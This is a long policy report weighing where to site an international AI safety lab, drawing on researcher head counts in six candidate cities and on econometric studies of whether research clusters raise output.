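# Where to Put an International AI Safety Lab

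## What the lab would do and what its site must provide

An international AI safety lab is a proposed public research body that several governments would fund and govern together. Its staff would study how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable and how to test them for dangerous behaviour. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada have each set up a national institute for such work, but when Chatham House, a London policy institute, reviewed the idea of an international lab after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, it found no single global body doing this work. To found one, governments would have to agree on a host city and on whether the researchers should all work in one place.

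The usual model for such a lab is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The phrase still has no fixed meaning. Some people use it for a project to train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), others for work on socially useful applications, and others for fundamental research, including on safety. A site that suits one of these purposes may not suit another.

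### A lab, a joint project or an inspectorate

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sketches the most ambitious version, in which companies and countries would merge their frontier work into one civilian project, secure its chips and data centres, agree on a safety plan, and then scale AI well beyond human intelligence. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Projects like these have to be built where there is enough electricity. Belfield estimates that a single training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses.

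An inspectorate, by contrast, checks other people's systems against rules. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor how well states enforce their own rules on frontier AI and might eventually inspect data centres. Much of that work would happen at the data centres, so the head office's location would probably matter more to diplomats than to inspectors.

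A safety lab would have no frontier model of its own and no power to enter anyone's premises. Chatham House points out that the lab would therefore depend on companies for information about the systems it most needs to study.

That dependence strengthens an objection to the whole idea. On this view, the world lacks enforcement and political will, and more research will not supply them. Governments should first agree on binding limits and then create a body to verify them, because an institute with no power over AI companies would not change their incentives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts restrictions first by setting out a treaty to postpone AI that far exceeds human ability. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information through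 verification.

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, uses car safety to argue that research should come before regulation. For decades, American regulators wrote rules in response to accident reports that often omitted the cause of the crash. Better rules came after insurers began to run crash tests. He argues that the rules would have been better from the start if the tests had come earlier.

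The disagreement is partly about timing. Belfield's own plan for an inspectorate starts with evaluations of frontier models and a network of national safety institutes, and doesn't reach trial inspections until its fifth phase. Someone has to devise working tests before inspectors can use them. The objection still holds as a point about priorities, because ministers could spend a year arguing over which capital gets a laboratory instead of working on a treaty, but it gives no reason to prefer one city to another.

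### What depends on the site

Geography largely determined where older kinds of big science could be done. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* gives the examples of telescopes, which need particular weather, altitude and remoteness, and CERN, which needs a huge underground space. An AI safety lab needs offices and a good network connection, which any large city can supply.

Its other needs are harder to meet. Chatham House lists computing facilities, stable funding, privileged access to companies' latest models and training data, and the status of an intergovernmental organisation (a body that states create by treaty, with its own legal personality). CERN has that status under its convention, along with privileges and immunities (exemptions from the host state's courts, taxes and immigration rules). Chatham House says this arrangement gives CERN more protection from political pressure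 than any national laboratory has. The lab would need the host state's agreement to get the same arrangement.

Access to models depends less directly on the site. A researcher with permission can query a model from anywhere, and Chatham House notes that some work on the inner mechanisms of models may not need the newest ones. But it also reports a worry that a new centre would draw safety researchers away from the leading companies, where they can better monitor risks first-hand. If that worry is right, it favours the San Francisco Bay Area and, to a lesser degree, London. A thorough test may also require a copy of the model, and companies will care about who could steal it.

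### What the proposals say about location

The most specific American plan is *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a 2022 Stanford University white paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues. It proposes a Multilateral AI Research Institute at an established university in the United States, with a laboratory on site and possibly satellite centres elsewhere. The institute would do AI research in general, and its members would be "like-minded" democracies. Zhang and colleagues reason that the institute could open sooner at a university, which already has the administration and facilities, and that a university setting would protect its academic independence. They also count stronger American leadership in AI as a benefit, though the allies who help fund the institute may not see it as one. All eight authors worked or studied at Stanford, in the Bay Area.

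European plans keep the institution in Europe but differ over how widely to distribute it. *A European Vision for AI*, from CLAIRE, a confederation of laboratories now called CAIRNE, combines a central facility, with computing on the scale of Google's, and a network of centres of excellence across the continent. More recently, the confederation's chair and deputy chair, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, have called for a single research centre under a treaty. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their argument that scattered investments in computing will not be enough unless talent, infrastructure and long-term public money come together in one institution.

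Frazier doubts that a common location would work. He thinks CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and features of particle physics that AI research does not share. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would convene experts at fixed intervals to agree on the state of knowledge. Such a panel would cost less and would suit a field whose researchers already work in many places. But it would review experiments that other people have run, and Frazier himself measures the quantity of risk research by the number of experiments. If there were too few, the panel could report the shortage but would not run the missing experiments itself.

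### The argument for one talent hub

The most detailed reasoning about sites is in *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. The report proposes an institution that would serve the European Union and build models as well as study them, so only part of the reasoning applies to a safety lab.

Juijn and colleagues write that companies, governments and national safety institutes compete for the same small group of researchers, and they cite an estimate that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain. They conclude that a new lab has to gather its people in one place, where insights pass easily between teams. As evidence, they point to technology start-ups, which cluster in Silicon Valley and benefit from the density of talent there.

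The chips also have to sit together, because thousands of them work on one model during a large training run, exchanging data at high speed, and long distances slow the whole run. Each member state would like a share of the hardware, but Juijn and colleagues consider a share for everyone an unacceptable waste of public money. They allow at most five campuses, connected by fast links. Their plan has 200,000 Nvidia superchips, so each campus would have at least 40,000, which they estimate is enough to match the training runs that leading companies had under way in 2024.

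People and chips, however, can live apart. A compute hub needs land, steady low-carbon power, good logistics and a strong internet connection. Juijn and colleagues offer the American example of researchers in California who use data centres in Arizona. Their conclusion is one talent hub and between one and five compute hubs. For the talent hub they give four criteria:

- good transport connections to neighbouring countries
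- an existing density of talent
- a metropolitan environment where researchers from abroad can settle in easily
- plenty of amenities

The firmest part of this is that staff and chips can be in different places, and it applies to a safety lab with little change. Such a lab would still need a good deal of computing, since Juijn and colleagues expect further progress in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a model) to take large amounts of it. But the lab could buy or borrow that capacity wherever power is cheap. The likely exception is secret work, which may require some staff to work in a guarded building. CFG plans a separate high-security tier for it. Staff account for only €4.5 billion of CFG's €31.5 billion budget over three years. A lab that trains no frontier models wouldn't need a giant chip purchase, so staff would take up a far larger share of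 its budget, and local pay and rents would matter more.

The step from scarcity to a single city is weaker. Scarcity is a reason to hire good people wherever they are, which could mean four offices as easily as one. It supports a single hub only if researchers also do better work side by side and enough of them are willing to move. Silicon Valley is one very successful case, and it cannot show how much of that success came from density. The report's own figures on willingness to move are mixed. More than 13% of the AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe have left for the United States, so people in this field do cross an ocean for work. But 71% have stayed in Europe, and a lab with one site in California or Singapore would have to persuade them to leave.

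### The case for spreading out

Juijn and colleagues grant that a decentralised institution would have more diversity of opinion, be open to more people and be more willing to experiment. Chatham House adds that AI safety research may need to be more dispersed than particle physics, because it covers values and social effects as well as technical behaviour, and because some risks appear only when people put a system to a particular use.

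CFG replies that none of this helps an institution that cannot recruit. It argues that competition for staff is so steep that only a concentrated hub has a chance, and that the benefits can still reach other places through open papers and datasets, remote access to models, and a scheme for sharing the gains among members. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about fairness, but it does less for diversity of opinion, because giving researchers in Lisbon a dataset does not give them a part in choosing the lab's research agenda.

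The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has since moved some way towards its critics. Its 2025 paper *Building CERN for AI* combines in-house teams with outside programmes modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency, which avoids hiring full-time researchers so that it can draw on people wherever they already work. It keeps the in-house teams because CFG thinks close collaboration is essential for security and for exchanging ideas quickly. CFG's later *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* again calls for a physical hub alongside distributed teams, and names Silicon Valley, London and Beijing as the places that draw researchers out of Europe.

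### Designs, cities and members

Most of the options fit one of three staffing designs. In a single-campus lab, nearly all research staff work at one site, as in CFG's 2024 plan. A hub-and-spoke lab has one main site and smaller offices in other cities. CLAIRE's plan is close to this, and so is the Stanford paper's if the satellite centres go ahead. A distributed lab has no dominant site, and its staff work from several cities or from home. In any of these designs, the computing can be located away from the staff.

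Six city regions are plausible hosts. The San Francisco Bay Area has OpenAI, Anthropic and much of the rest of the industry. London has the headquarters of Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Paris is home to the model developer Mistral and is the only one of the six in the European Union. Zurich has ETH, a leading technical university, and Switzerland already hosts CERN. Montreal has Mila, the research institute Yoshua Bengio founded. Singapore is the only candidate in Asia. All six would do well on CFG's criteria for transport and amenities, but they differ much more in how many researchers they already have. CFG's list leaves out visas, legal status and relations between rival powers, which matter much more when the candidates range from California to Singapore than when the host is certain to be an EU country.

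What the site must provide also depends on which states join the lab. Zhang and colleagues envisage a lab for allied states only. CFG's blueprint is narrower, starting with states of the EU and the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. That membership would cover four of the six cities, but not San Francisco or Singapore. The lab could instead include China. Chatham House observes that most leading AI companies are in the United States or China, and that rivalry between the two arguably makes a new international body harder to found now than after the Second World War. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his allied project. An allied lab can choose among the six cities mostly on staff, cost and law, but a lab that includes China also needs a host that both Washington and Beijing will accept and that will let Chinese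 scientists in to work.

The evidence on these choices varies in quality. Head counts show where researchers are today but give little indication of who would move. Econometric studies can estimate how much a person's output changes in a larger cluster, though usually in fields other than AI safety. Experiments on remote work are better at isolating cause, but most are shorter than a research programme. The histories of CERN and similar bodies cover real laboratories with member states, but there are too few of them for statistical analysis. Prices are exact but soon go out of date. Statutes and treaties determine what a host can offer now, although a government that badly wants the lab can change some of them. The evidence for what the US and Chinese governments would accept is what each has said and signed so far, and either can change its position.

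## Head counts of AI researchers in the candidate cities

The most useful international count of AI researchers goes by country, not by city. It appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The figures come from Zeki, a company that searches public records for people who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. Zeki leaves out people who only apply existing technology. By that definition, Stanford HAI reports, there are 658,000 "top AI talent" outside China, which the data does not cover. For the six host countries, the 2025 figures are:

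| Candidate | Country | AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 inhabitants | Share with a PhD | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | 42.0% | +26.00 |
| London | United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | 51.1% | +5.17 |
| Montreal | Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 | 36.6% | −7.08 |
| Paris | France | 18,820 | 27.5 | 40.7% | +0.08 |
| Zurich | Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | 43.6% | +0.25 |
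| Singapore | Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | 36.0% | −2.58 |

The United States has more than six times as many AI researchers as Britain, but they work all over the country, so the national total is no guide to how many live near San Francisco. Canada has the same problem on a smaller scale, because Toronto is a major centre as well as Montreal. If a fifth of Canada's researchers were in Montreal, the city would have about 6,300, slightly fewer than Singapore, where the national total is also the city total.

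Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head in the world, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants. This rate is a fair sign of how far a country specialises in AI, but a poor guide to where to put a laboratory, because hiring depends on the number of researchers within reach rather than their share of the population. The comparison also favours Singapore, because it sets a city against whole countries, including their rural areas.

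Britain has only 9% more AI authors and inventors than Canada, but its lead is much larger among those with PhDs. About half of Britain's hold a doctorate, against just over a third of Canada's, which works out at roughly 17,600 people in Britain and 11,500 in Canada. That difference matters to a lab that wants people with formal research training, though a doctorate is an imperfect sign of research ability, particularly in a field as young as AI safety, where some well-known researchers don't have one.

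### Arrivals and departures

Net flow is the number of people who move into a country minus the number who leave it. For the United States, it peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and had fallen to 26.0 by 2025. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a news post about the report, describes the decline as an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of AI scholars "moving to the United States", but the chart beside those words shows arrivals minus departures. Net flow would also fall if arrivals held steady and departures rose, so the 89% figure is weak evidence that researchers abroad have lost interest in American jobs.

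The numbers are also small. Each is a twelve-month rolling average, and every value for 2025 is a whole number divided by twelve, so the unit is probably people per month. If so, the United States gained about 312 people over the year, Britain 62, Switzerland three and France one, while Canada lost 85 and Singapore 31. Singapore's loss, proportionally the largest of the six, is less than half of one per cent of its researchers.

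At the peak rate in 2022, the United States would have gained about 3,900 people in a year, more than a third of everyone Zeki now counts in Switzerland. A lab in London or Zurich may find it easier to recruit internationally now than it would have then, if the people who no longer go to the United States are willing to go elsewhere. A net figure doesn't show whether they are.

### Who counts as an AI professional

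A second dataset gives a different ranking. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, uses data from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles and job advertisements. Interface counts about 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries as of September 2025, with 6.94 per 1,000 inhabitants in Singapore and 3.25 in Switzerland. Zeki's figure is about 1.1 per 1,000 for both countries.

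So Singapore and Switzerland are level in one count, while Singapore has twice the density in the other. The populations of the two countries are the same in both, so the difference must come from who is included. Interface sorts people into three tiers:

- Tier 0 covers people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry, and people in neighbouring fields who have shown an interest in AI.
- Tier 1 covers software developers and data scientists who do not build advanced AI systems.
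- Tier 2 covers researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models.

The headline densities add all three together. In San Francisco, Interface finds 23.86 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 3.34, or about one in seven, are deep-learning researchers or engineers. The proportion in Germany is similar. A safety lab would hire some software engineers, but most of the people in these totals would never apply to it and could not do its research.

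Interface counts more than six times as many people as Zeki does in Singapore, and three times as many in Switzerland. The most likely explanation is that Singapore has unusually many software and data workers per researcher. Interface links Singapore's position to sustained investment in becoming an AI hub, and mentions a national training scheme that had more than half a million participants in 2025. Such a scheme can spread AI skills through an economy without producing many people who could design an experiment on a frontier model. Zeki's narrower definition is therefore better for a research lab, and under it Switzerland has about 50% more people than Singapore.

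Interface's city ranking uses a broad definition of AI professionals, which can badly mislead a government choosing a site for an AI safety lab. Bengaluru ranks first with more than 207,000, over twice as many as any American city, but largely because of people who build and maintain ordinary software. The city has a very large software industry and more than 880 "global capability centres", the in-house technology offices of multinational companies. India leads the world in the two broader tiers, while the United States leads in deep-learning researchers and engineers.

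Interface also ranks Bengaluru first per head, which is hard to reconcile with its description of Silicon Valley as the densest concentration. To beat San Francisco's 23.86 per 1,000, Bengaluru would need fewer than 8.7 million inhabitants, and current estimates are well above ten million. The classification is also somewhat noisy. The language model that sorted the profiles agreed with human judgement on 80% of a test set of 100. Such errors may largely cancel out across a whole country, but a difference of a few places in the ranking between two cities means little.

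### The disagreement about Paris

Munich, Amsterdam and Berlin are the only EU cities among Interface's top 25 metropolitan areas by number of AI professionals. Paris's absence is surprising, since it has dozens of AI laboratories. But *Atlas* (2023), a survey of European technical workers by the American venture-capital firm Sequoia, names Paris as one of the cities with momentum in AI. Sequoia also ranks it second in Europe by number of workers in nearly every technical speciality.

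The two sources are about two years apart, and Interface believes that France has lost ground in the meantime, citing among other things a fall in visas for salaried workers. But a drop from second in Europe to below Berlin would be surprisingly large for two years, so some of the gap probably comes from measurement. Differences in how readily French and German engineers keep professional profiles online, or in where each metropolitan area ends, could explain part of it. Interface also warns that countries with strict data protection may have fewer public profiles, but that can't explain much here because France and Germany have the same EU data-protection law.

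Zeki's figures partly support Interface's. Zeki counts 48,520 AI authors and inventors in Germany and only 18,820 in France, so France trails in both datasets. However, French research is more concentrated in the capital than German research is in any one city. If half of the French total worked in or near Paris, the region would have about 9,400 researchers, almost as many as all of Switzerland. Paris therefore seems to have fewer researchers than its reputation suggests, though more than its absence from a list of 25 cities implies.

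City figures for London and Zurich come mainly from *A Talented Home for AI*, a report by the investor Sequoia. It puts London at about 20,000 engineers with some AI expertise, more than double any other European city, so Paris and Zurich each have fewer than 10,000. These engineers make up 9% of London's technical workforce, whereas AI engineers are 14% of software engineers in Zurich and 17% in Dublin. Like Interface, Sequoia counts many people who use AI without doing research on it. Its data is also from about 2023, before much of the recent hiring, and it wrote the report for founders deciding where to recruit engineers. The data is good enough to show that London has the largest pool in Europe by a wide margin. The report doesn't cover Montreal, so the best available figure for that city is still an unknown share of Canada's 31,450.

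### The safety researchers

The group that a safety lab would most like to hire is far smaller. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety worldwide and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. There is less than one full-time technical safety worker for every thousand people in Zeki's count, so a city could rank high in AI research and have almost nobody working on technical safety.

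The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that this method counted only people at groups that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so missed many academics who do similar work under another name. He added that the list omitted several Chinese groups and gave his own centre 10 technical staff when he would have said 18. The author accepted the main point. The true total is therefore probably well above 600, and the technical workforce has also been growing by about 21% a year.

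The post lists employers without their locations, but most have a clear main office. Twelve of the larger ones are in the San Francisco Bay Area, with about 230 technical staff in total. The biggest is Anthropic, with an estimated 40. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, has 31, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has 29. The post counts only 15 at OpenAI because it defines safety work inside companies narrowly.

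London comes second, with about 120 technical staff at five employers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also has a San Francisco office, accounts for 50 of them and is the largest technical employer on the list. Google DeepMind has 30, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has 19. The split between the two regions is approximate, because DeepMind has safety staff in California and Anthropic has an office in London. Together, the two regions have more than half of the people identified in the field, and the other four candidates are far behind.

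Montreal has LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, with an estimated 10 staff. The only entry for Zurich is Lakera, an AI security company, with three. Paris and Singapore have no technical employer on the list, although two French policy groups, SaferAI and CeSIA, have 19 people between them. These figures are low partly because the list leaves out Singapore's national AI safety institute, as well as Mila and ETH, where researchers work on the reliability of models without belonging to a safety organisation. The undercount of academics probably disadvantages Montreal and Zurich most, because universities are the main reason to consider them, but it would have to be very large for either city to match London.

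Publication records provide a check on the count of academic researchers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 40% of these articles had American authors and 19% had European authors. Among the most-cited tenth, the shares were 58% and 15%. Six hundred people are unlikely to have written 30,000 articles, but ETO uses a much wider definition of AI safety, which includes algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning.

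Widening the definition doesn't help the smaller candidates much. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a later update, nine of the ten institutions with the most safety articles are American and the tenth is Tsinghua University in Beijing. None of the ten is in London, Paris, Zurich, Montreal or Singapore. Oxford, about an hour from London by train, enters the top ten when ETO counts only highly cited articles. Publication counts understate London's safety work, since the AI Security Institute and the companies put much of it into reports, blog posts and private tests.

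### Training programmes and company offices

A new lab could not staff itself from the existing AI safety field without damaging that field. Hiring 200 technical researchers would take a third of the 2025 total, and many of those people already do the work the lab is supposed to expand. The lab would have to bring in newcomers and researchers from other parts of machine learning, so the general counts of AI researchers still matter, as does the presence of people who can train the recruits.

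The main training programmes are in the same two regions as the employers. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has its main base in Berkeley and also runs in London. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, hosts visiting researchers and fellowships, and LISA provides a shared office and training programmes in London. These three organisations have 48 staff according to the forum post, but that number leaves out most of the participants, who come for a few months and then look for jobs. A lab nearby could meet them before they finished. A lab in Singapore or Zurich would need to build its own programme or persuade graduates of the existing ones to move again.

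Company offices are a larger source of experienced people. OpenAI plans to make London its biggest research hub outside San Francisco, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. The company says staff there will "own key components" of its frontier research and have already worked on GPT-5.2 and its coding system, Codex. Such announcements are partly publicity, and this one gave no head count. But OpenAI has had a London office since 2023, its first outside the United States, and the expansion gives the city research staff from a second frontier developer, alongside Google DeepMind.

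The other candidate cities also have such offices. Google has a large engineering centre in Zurich, where OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired researchers, and Meta has run AI research laboratories in Paris and Montreal. Counts of finished models miss most of this activity. Stanford HAI lists one notable model each for Britain, France and Canada for 2025, despite Google DeepMind's presence in London.

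A nearby company office is both a source of recruits and a competitor for them. Someone who wants to leave OpenAI's London hub for public research could join a London lab without selling a house or changing a child's school, and could move back just as easily. Public employers may compete too. The British government has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use frontier models to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine development. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will each contribute £100 million in model credits. The Biosecurity Lab will mainly need life scientists, but it will also need people who understand frontier models, and an international lab in Britain would be recruiting some of the same people.

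### Who would move

These counts don't show how many researchers would take a job at a public lab. The Bay Area's 230 safety staff already have jobs in a place where they can change employers without moving, and some would refuse to work for governments. A smaller city could supply more recruits than a larger one if its researchers were more willing to leave their jobs. Head counts also give a new graduate the same weight as someone who can lead a team of twenty, and a lab's first ten hires would probably need to be able to lead teams of that size.

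Some indirect evidence suggests that AI workers move between countries. Only 35.8% of AI professionals in Switzerland took their university degree there. Some of the others came from just across the German or French border, but Zurich clearly can attract people from other countries when the job is good. Interface also finds that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the period it has studied. This is compatible with Zeki's positive American net flow, because the United States can lose people to Europe while gaining more from India and elsewhere. The shift suggests that a European site is a more realistic offer to someone in California than it was a few years ago.

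According to Sequoia, 15% of technology workers in Paris are open to new roles, which is above the European average. If the same share held among the 230 safety researchers in the Bay Area, about 35 would consider a new job. That probably overstates how many a lab overseas could recruit, because people who are open to a new role may not be willing to move overseas for a public salary.

Some people cannot move whatever the offer. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post on the same forum, argues for hubs in more cities partly for their sake, but concedes that a new hub might do net harm by drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington and London. If most safety researchers with families or partners' careers to consider would stay where they are, an international lab would have to hire mostly where researchers already work. If most would move for the right project, their current locations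 matter much less, and Zurich or Montreal becomes a serious option.

The identified field is small enough that the founding governments could survey almost all of it fairly cheaply, asking each person whether they would accept a named post, at a stated salary, in each of the six cities. People overstate their willingness to move when an offer is hypothetical, so the governments would need to discount the answers. A better test would be to recruit the director and the first few team leaders before choosing the site, and ask each of them who would come with them and to which cities.

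## Econometric studies of whether clusters raise research output

Inventors in large technology clusters file more patents each than inventors in small ones. Clusters may make people more productive, because they hear about useful ideas sooner and find better collaborators. Alternatively, productive people may move to clusters and would have done equally well elsewhere. If clusters raise output, the founding governments have a reason to pay for a site in one. If they only attract good people, a lab that can persuade the same people to come to Zurich would produce just as much there.

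Economists measure the relationship with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in a person's output that goes with a 1% change in the size of the cluster. A cluster here means one research field in one city, and its size is the number of people active in it. The usual model is

y = A × S^α

where y is a person's output, S is cluster size, α is the elasticity, and A covers everything else about the person and the place. Multiplying the cluster's size by ten multiplies output by 10^α. An elasticity of zero would mean that size makes no difference.

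The problem is that A may differ between large and small clusters. Following the same people for many years solves part of this problem, because comparing each person with themselves removes lasting differences in talent. People who move between cities are especially informative because their surroundings change suddenly. But some people move just as their careers are taking off. A local subsidy can also both bring inventors to a city and pay for more patents, which would look like an effect of the cluster.

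### Moretti's estimate and Wiebe's corrections

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) provides the best-known estimate, using data on 109,846 inventors and American patents filed between 1971 and 2007. In computer science, the ten largest clusters had 69% of American inventors in the field. Moretti compared each inventor's patents in years when the cluster around them was larger or smaller, controlling for the inventor, firm, city and technology. For the top tenth of inventors, ranked by lifetime patents, the elasticity of patents with respect to cluster size was 0.0676.

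Moretti used two further tests to support the claim that larger clusters raise inventors' output. First, he tracked inventors for five years before and after a move to see whether their output had started to rise before they left. Second, he used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict changes in the size of the local cluster, so as to isolate growth unrelated to local subsidies.

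Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, found that both published tests are flawed. The study of moves left out the change in cluster size that a move produces, and when Wiebe included it in the model, he found no effect. The code for the other test was meant to calculate the yearly change in each city's number of inventors, but the data were not sorted by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's number from another's. With this error corrected, the estimate is no longer statistically significant.

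These results don't show that clusters have no effect. As Wiebe notes, the data may record some moves that never happened, which would bias the estimate of a real effect towards zero. An effect of a few per cent is also hard to detect among the 3,834 movers in his sample. Cluster size is still positively correlated with research output, but there is no good evidence that it causes the higher output.

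The *American Economic Review*, which published the original paper, printed the comment in its July 2026 issue without a reply from Moretti. Wiebe says in his post *Moretti replication published in AER* that Moretti never answered his 2023 email but later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback. Wiebe's work began as a small commission from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that relied on Moretti's paper in its housing policy grants. Wiebe advises readers, "don't update too much on this paper."

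Wiebe's other corrections have mixed implications. In the appendix, he finds that the correlation is much stronger in large clusters than in small ones, which Moretti's code had hidden. He also reports a negative elasticity for the 90% of inventors outside the top tenth by patents, and suggests that large clusters may crowd out less productive people. But that split is partly circular, because if clusters do raise output, inventors who worked in large ones are more likely to earn enough patents to reach the top tenth.

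Wiebe also reverses Moretti's finding on quality, reporting that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations. This is less secure than his other corrections. His preferred measure divides a patent's citations among its inventors but still counts it as one whole patent, so a patent with four inventors scores lower than an equally cited patent with one. Larger clusters have larger teams, which may explain some of the decline. On a different measure of a patent's importance, the effect is close to zero once he adds all the controls. When he weights each patent by its citations, the elasticity for top inventors falls by only a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, in a model that gives higher figures than Moretti's.

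### A move to a cluster ten times larger

If Moretti's elasticity is causal, a researcher who moves from a cluster of 100 people to one of 1,000 would increase her output by a factor of 10^0.0676, or 1.168. If she used to produce six papers every two years, she would now produce seven. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates from the patent data.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Cluster twice as large | Cluster ten times as large |
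|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti, top tenth of inventors | 0.0676 | +4.8% | +16.8% |
| Wiebe, same group, repaired data | 0.0588 | +4.2% | +14.5% |
| Wiebe, smallest quarter of clusters | 0.0192 | +1.3% | +4.5% |
| Wiebe, largest quarter of clusters | 0.1432 | +10.4% | +39.1% |
| Wiebe, other 90% of inventors | −0.0346 | −2.4% | −7.7% |

By Moretti's estimate, a very large difference in cluster size brings a fairly modest gain in research output. A lab with a fixed budget would lose that entire gain if salaries were 17% higher in the larger cluster.

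The lab would also enlarge whatever cluster it joined. According to the forum estimates in the previous section, about 230 technical safety researchers are in the San Francisco Bay Area, 120 in London and 10 in Montreal. If the lab brought 200 more from elsewhere, its cluster would have 430 in the Bay Area, 320 in London or 210 in Montreal. The Bay Area cluster would then be about twice the size of the Montreal one rather than 23 times, and the predicted advantage for the lab's staff of being there instead of in Montreal would be 5%. For London, the advantage over Montreal would be 3%.

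Splitting the lab up would reduce predicted output more than locating it outside California would. If the lab had ten offices of 20 people, each in a city that already had 10 safety researchers, everyone would work in a cluster of 30. Putting all 200 in one of those cities would make a cluster of 210, seven times as large, and raise predicted output by 14%. So even if the elasticity is causal, it's a better argument for putting the staff together than for choosing California.

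This depends on who counts as part of the cluster. If a safety researcher learns as much from other machine-learning researchers as from safety specialists, the cluster includes many thousands of people, 200 new arrivals barely change its size, and the Bay Area keeps most of its advantage. The patent studies can't show whether this is the case, because they group inventors into broad fields such as computer science.

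### Newcomers and chance meetings

Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, test whether a newcomer makes the people already in a place more productive. They use American patent applications from 1977 to 2009 to track 9,178 moves by top inventors (the most productive 5% over the previous ten years). Because good inventors may choose places that are already improving, Murata and Nakajima predict the moves from differences between states in income tax on high earners. A tax rise in New Jersey, for example, may lead an inventor to move to Texas for reasons unrelated to research there.

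One more top inventor raises the patent output of local inventors by an estimated 6%. The estimated gain is 4% among local inventors who neither share an employer with the newcomer nor have patented with them. These estimates are the best recent evidence that knowledge spreads through a city beyond the people who work together.

The 6% gain can't apply to every arrival in every area. One area received 81 top inventors in a single year, and 81 successive gains of 6% would have multiplied its output by more than a hundred. The average area received one every two or three years, so the estimate probably describes such places better than it describes Silicon Valley. Taxes on high earners also lead investors and executives to move, and the estimate would include any gain those people bring.

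For a public lab, the 4% is a benefit to the host city that the lab doesn't capture. This helps explain why a government might want to host the lab, and why the other members might ask the host to pay a larger share.

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, looked more closely at how knowledge spreads between employers. They used smartphone location data to identify about 51,500 people who worked at patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University in 2016 and 2017. They counted two people as meeting when their phones were in the same place at the same time, then checked whether firms whose staff met more often cited each other's patents more often.

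Firms also arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, so a simple correlation would exaggerate the effect of meeting. To avoid this, Atkin and colleagues looked at the neighbours of each pair of firms. If staff at these neighbours, which are in unrelated industries, often run into each other, the roads, housing and cafés probably make chance meetings likely for the original pair too. They left out meetings within five kilometres of either firm, in case the firms had chosen their offices to be near the meeting places.

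They estimate that cutting meetings by a quarter would reduce citations between the firms by about 8%. Vereckey, in *New study quantifies the impact of face-to-face interactions on innovation*, reports their projection that if half of a region's office staff worked from home, meetings would fall by 35.1% and citations by 11.8%. The next section covers experiments on remote teams, which test such effects more directly.

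The result concerns the flow of knowledge, and a firm can cite its neighbours more often without inventing more. Atkin and colleagues add that Silicon Valley is known for frequent meetings between firms, so the effect may be smaller in other technology hubs. It may also be smaller for a lab whose staff test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, because they can't discuss the most interesting part of their work with someone they meet in a café. They could still listen, but people tend to share less with someone who can't share much in return.

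### Scientists who lost their colleagues

Studies of academic science give much less support to clusters. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) used the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists in 1933 as a natural experiment. Some departments lost excellent scientists for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work, while others lost nobody. Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in these departments, using data from all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that losing local colleagues, even very distinguished ones, reduced the remaining scientists' output.

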